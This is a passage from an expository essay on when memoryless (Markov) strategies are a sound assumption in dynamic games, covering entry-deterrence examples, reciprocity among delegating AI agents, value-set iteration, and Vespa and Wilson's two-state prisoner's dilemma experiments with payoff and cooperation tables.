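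With simultaneous moves, memory of a single round can be enough. In another of their examples, an incumbent and a new entrant choose at the same time. The entrant stays out and the incumbent prepares to fight as long as both did so in the previous round. Otherwise the entrant comes in and the incumbent accommodates. Let z be the incumbent's one-round gain from not preparing to fight while the entrant stays out, and set its loss per round from entry to 1. The incumbent keeps preparing to fight if (1 − γ)z < γ, so with z = 1 a discount factor γ above ½ is enough. All the incentives are strict, so small shocks don't disturb them.

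Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the Markov assumption is easier to justify for entry, exit and investment, which firms can plausibly decide one after another, than for day-to-day price competition.

### Objections to the restriction

The main objection to the memoryless restriction is that it excludes reciprocity by assumption. *History Matters* (Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that delegate tasks to one another, gives a two-round example. In round 1, agent A can give up 0.1 to give agent B a reward of 1. In round 2, B can give A a reward of 9 without losing anything. If B gives this reward only if A helped in round 1, A helps, and A gets 8.9 and B gets 6. Without memory, A has no reason to help, and B gets at most 5 in any deterministic equilibrium.

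This example is weaker than it looks. In one Markov equilibrium, B always gives A the 9, so A gets 9 and B gets 5. Compared with that equilibrium, memory helps only B. B also reciprocates only because it is indifferent between its choices in round 2. With a small private shock to its payoffs, B would do whatever the shock favoured and would no longer reward A's help. The keep-or-send agreement with strict incentives is better evidence that the restriction to Markov strategies can exclude sensible behaviour.

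Nor does the restriction exclude every kind of punishment. If a rival's last price is still in force when a firm sets its own, the firm can react to it with a Markov policy, and Bhaskar and colleagues point out that such reactions can sustain collusion. Sometimes the rules themselves do the punishing. Gan and Majumdar (2025), in *Value-Set Iteration*, describe a prisoner's dilemma that continues only while both players cooperate. With a discount factor of 2/3, always cooperating is worth three times the reward for one round of cooperation. A player who defects collects once and the game is over. So cooperation is an equilibrium if defecting pays at most three times as much as cooperating for one round, and the players need no memory at all. (With a known last round, cooperation unravels from the end.)

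Another objection is that the prediction depends on how the modeller defines the state. Maskin and Tirole's test excludes any record that doesn't affect payoffs, such as a public mark showing whether an incumbent has ever failed to fight an entrant. But Bhaskar and colleagues show that if the mark lasts forever, an equilibrium in which entrants respond to it survives small private shocks. A record of only the previous round's outcome doesn't support such an equilibrium when players move in turn. A modeller who applies only the payoff test would miss whether the market has a lasting record.

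Lu and colleagues propose building such a record deliberately. Their agents pay each other in virtual money, and an agent's balance summarises how much it has helped in the past. Agents can't spend more than they hold, so the balance also limits what they can do next and therefore belongs in the state even under Maskin and Tirole's test.

The argument from simplicity also has limits, because a stationary policy is easy to write down but can be hard to find. Gan and Majumdar look for the best correlated equilibrium, in which a referee privately recommends actions. Finding the best stationary one is intractable, but with history-dependent policies they can compute an approximately best one in polynomial time when the number of players, discount factor and error tolerance are fixed. Their algorithm stores a set of achievable values for each state instead of policies. It starts with sets that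 are too large and repeatedly removes any combination of values that no recommendation could deliver without giving a player a reason to disobey.

### What people do in the laboratory

Experiments can test the restriction directly, because the experimenter knows the payoffs and sees the whole history. Vespa and Wilson had pairs of students play a prisoner's dilemma with two states. The payoffs, in US cents, were:

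| | Both cooperate | Both defect | One defects (defector, cooperator) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low state | 100 each | 60 each | 125, 30 |
| High state | 200 each | 190 each | 280, 130 |

Play starts in the low state, moves to the high state only if both players cooperate, and returns to the low state only if both defect. After each round the game continues with probability ¾, which takes the place of a discount factor. In the only symmetric Markov perfect equilibrium, both players cooperate in the low state and defect in the high one, so play alternates between the two states and each player expects 554 cents. With a trigger policy that returns to this equilibrium after any defection, they can cooperate in both states and expect 700 cents each.

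Most subjects based their choices on the history of play and tried to reach the efficient outcome. About a fifth of the choice sequences fitted the Markov equilibrium, and hardly any fitted another memoryless policy. Even that fifth may overestimate memoryless play, since a player whose threats are never tested can look memoryless.

The full experiment had eight versions of the game and 350 subjects. Adding small random changes to the payoffs, or making defection less tempting, left most play history-dependent. Cooperation fell substantially when the state changed at random instead of in response to the players' actions, because full cooperation was no longer an equilibrium, even with memory. In that version, the game left the low state with probability 0.6 and the high state with probability 0.2. A player in the high state could expect 729 cents from cooperating under the trigger policy,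 but 758 from defecting once. Markov play became more common when a player's action affected the other's payoff only in later rounds, through the state.

In a second experiment, Vespa and Wilson (2019, *Experimenting with the transition rule in dynamic games*) chose payoffs that made defecting in both states the only Markov perfect equilibrium under every transition rule. They assigned 252 students to six versions, and each student played 15 games with changing partners. In the "difficult" versions, a player who defected alone in the high state gained 50 cents more than in the "easy" ones, and the partner lost 50 cents more. The table gives the share of cooperative choices in the last five games.

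| How the state changes | Easy | Difficult |
|---|---|---|
| In response to the players' actions | 63% | 61% |
| At random | 56% | 38% |
| Never (drawn once per game) | 60% | 35% |

Memoryless equilibrium predicts 0% cooperation in all six cells. With a trigger policy, full cooperation is an equilibrium in every cell except the two where the cooperation rates were 38% and 35%. So whether a history-dependent equilibrium was possible predicted where cooperation would hold up, but not how high it would be. Subjects also punished partners who defected, which is hard to explain if they cooperated only out of generosity.

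Theories with memory also failed to explain one result. When the state never changed, games in the low state had the same rules in the easy and difficult versions, but cooperation was 64% in the easy version and 46% in the difficult one. The gap was absent at the start and grew as subjects gained experience of the high state, so bad experiences in one state apparently reduced cooperation in the other.

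Subjects' play has looked closer to memoryless in games with many states. Vespa and Wilson review experiments by Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey in which groups build a durable public good, with the accumulated stock as the state. Behaviour changed across treatments as the Markov equilibrium predicts. In Vespa's common-pool experiment, where players draw on a shared resource and the state is what remains of it, memoryless policies could account for the choices of a majority of subjects. Vespa's result is more direct evidence, because average behaviour can move in the predicted direction even if individuals react to the past.

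A large state space may discourage punishment because a change in someone's behaviour could be a breach of an agreement or a response to the new state. But these games also differ from the two-state dilemmas in other ways, including how players affect one another, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of states, which Vespa and Wilson leave to future experiments.

They did find that a simple index, adapted from research on repeated prisoner's dilemmas, tracked how often subjects played the Markov equilibrium across their eight versions. In the repeated game, such an index measures how confident a player must be that the partner will cooperate conditionally before it pays to do the same. A calculation of this kind for the first two-state game compares the trigger policy with the Markov equilibrium policy:

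| Expected total for a player using | Partner uses the trigger policy | Partner uses the Markov policy |
|---|---|---|
| the trigger policy | 700 | 538 |
| the Markov policy | 651 | 554 |

The trigger policy gains 49 cents against a partner who also uses it and loses 16 cents against one who doesn't, so it is the better choice for anyone who thinks the chance of meeting such a partner is at least 25%. The same calculation works for any game where a Markov perfect equilibrium is proposed as a forecast. The lower this threshold is, the less safe it is to assume that players will ignore the past.
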